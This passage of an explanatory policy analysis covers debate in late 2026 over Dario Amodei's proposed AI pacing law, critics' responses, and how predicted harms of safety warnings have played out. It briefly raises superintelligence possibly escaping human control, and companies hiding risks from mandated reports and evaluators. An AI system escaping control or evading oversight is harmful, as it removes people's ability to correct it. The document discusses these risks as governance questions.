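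Amodei (2026) defended Anthropic's strategy in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He argued that a leading company can start a "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a safety practice, he said, some people choose to work there because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admitted that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic makes the world safer depends on which effect is larger, and we can't determine that from stories about recruitment.

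Amodei then proposed a law, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises its five elements:

| Element | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess dangers before they train advanced models or use them internally |
| Testing | Independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get access to the company much like an employee's |
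| Speed limit | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successor |
| Pacing | Companies meet safety thresholds before they make models more capable |

He opposed a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI would bring great benefits, and he believed companies could build it safely. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and did not want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. On these points he asked for more regulation of his own company than Obernolte had wanted.

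Later the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman went further in one respect by suggesting shared limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. Brockman had helped to fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed state AI laws. He could consistently support national limits and oppose state ones, but he had so far put his money into opposing state laws.

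Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", saying that firms making many small, customised models could not afford its fixed costs. This objection would be strong against a law that covered every model, but much weaker against one limited to the largest developers, as California's SB 53 is. But some safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify, and an exemption that met his objection would leave that concern unaddressed.

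Other critics thought the plan too weak. Casar replied that "laws are better" than blog posts and promoted his ban. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supported most of the plan but doubted that it would constrain a company determined to get around it. He argued that a company could write a risk report that met the law's requirements but hid what mattered, and that tests achieve little unless somebody has to act on the results. He also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had given embedded evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

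Mowshowitz asked Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. If he would, his main objection is to stopping alone, and he and the supporters of a ban disagree chiefly about whether governments can get China to cooperate. If he would not, they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much people would lose by waiting.

The effect of this public quarrel on the standing of AI safety is hard to know. It let opponents easily dismiss the whole subject by quoting one group of worried people against another. But it also meant that politicians heard several detailed proposals instead of a single sentence, and nobody involved argued that the danger was imaginary.

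### How the predicted harms have turned out

No government has imposed a pause, so nobody can yet say whether one would drive AI research to less careful places. RANE warned that the June restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. This is possible, but the restrictions lasted 19 days for Fable 5 and 12 for GPT-5.6, which is too short to cause much of the migration that Belrose described. Customers may have learned that an American model can suddenly become unavailable, and the effects of that could outlast the shutdown.

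Amodei's waiting period would be a better test if Congress adopted it. At Belrose's rate of progress, hardware would improve by only about 5–7% in 60 to 90 days, so the wait would not cause much of a sudden leap. The more serious danger is that careful companies would fall behind careless ones. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He called this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. OpenAI had also made delays recently, but if the other companies do not follow, the two could lose ground to less careful competitors.

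State control without enough expertise or accountability has partly happened. A department that regulates exports switched off a public product, using a tool designed to stop specific uses such as building weapons. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this case-by-case approach a "shadow AI policy". The National Security Agency, which was involved, does have relevant expertise in hacking. The larger problem is that outsiders cannot check how officials use their power. Conner points out that officials could give early access to one political party and not the other without the public finding out, though he offers no evidence that they have done so.

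Extinction warnings are little to blame for this, because officials were reacting mainly to hacking. The lack of a law seems to have mattered more. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rules and Congress had passed nothing to replace them, so officials who became alarmed about a model had to improvise with export controls. De Mooy thinks security reviews before release are reasonable in principle and suggests publishing the capability level that triggers one. The government did something similar for encryption. It published the key lengths that export rules covered but kept its assessment methods secret. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to set out a clear process that would bind later administrations too. People who fear overregulation and people who fear extinction could both support such a process.

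There is more evidence that belief in AI's power feeds a national race, but that belief is hard to trace to the warnings. Trump's remark about winners and losers fits the prediction well, but he had already made American leadership in AI official policy in January 2025, when his administration was dismissing talk of safety. Companies had also been advertising the technology's power to investors all along. Some of the people giving the warnings also encourage the race. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and he supports three bills to tighten controls on exports of AI chips and other technology. In early December, lawmakers were still negotiating over whether to include the bills in the annual defence bill. Tighter controls might slow China down and give American companies time to be careful, or they might persuade China that it is too risky to cooperate.

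The White House accord is the most plausible example of a symbolic measure, because it let Trump and six companies show that they had responded to the alarm without creating any new legal duties. But there is little sign so far that it reduced the pressure for regulation. Two months later the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both signed it, were asking for more, and The Business Times reported that the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections had made a safety law more likely. In 2023 Biden followed voluntary promises with a binding order after about three months. The accord is not yet that old, and the Congress that will decide whether to replace it with a law does not meet until January.
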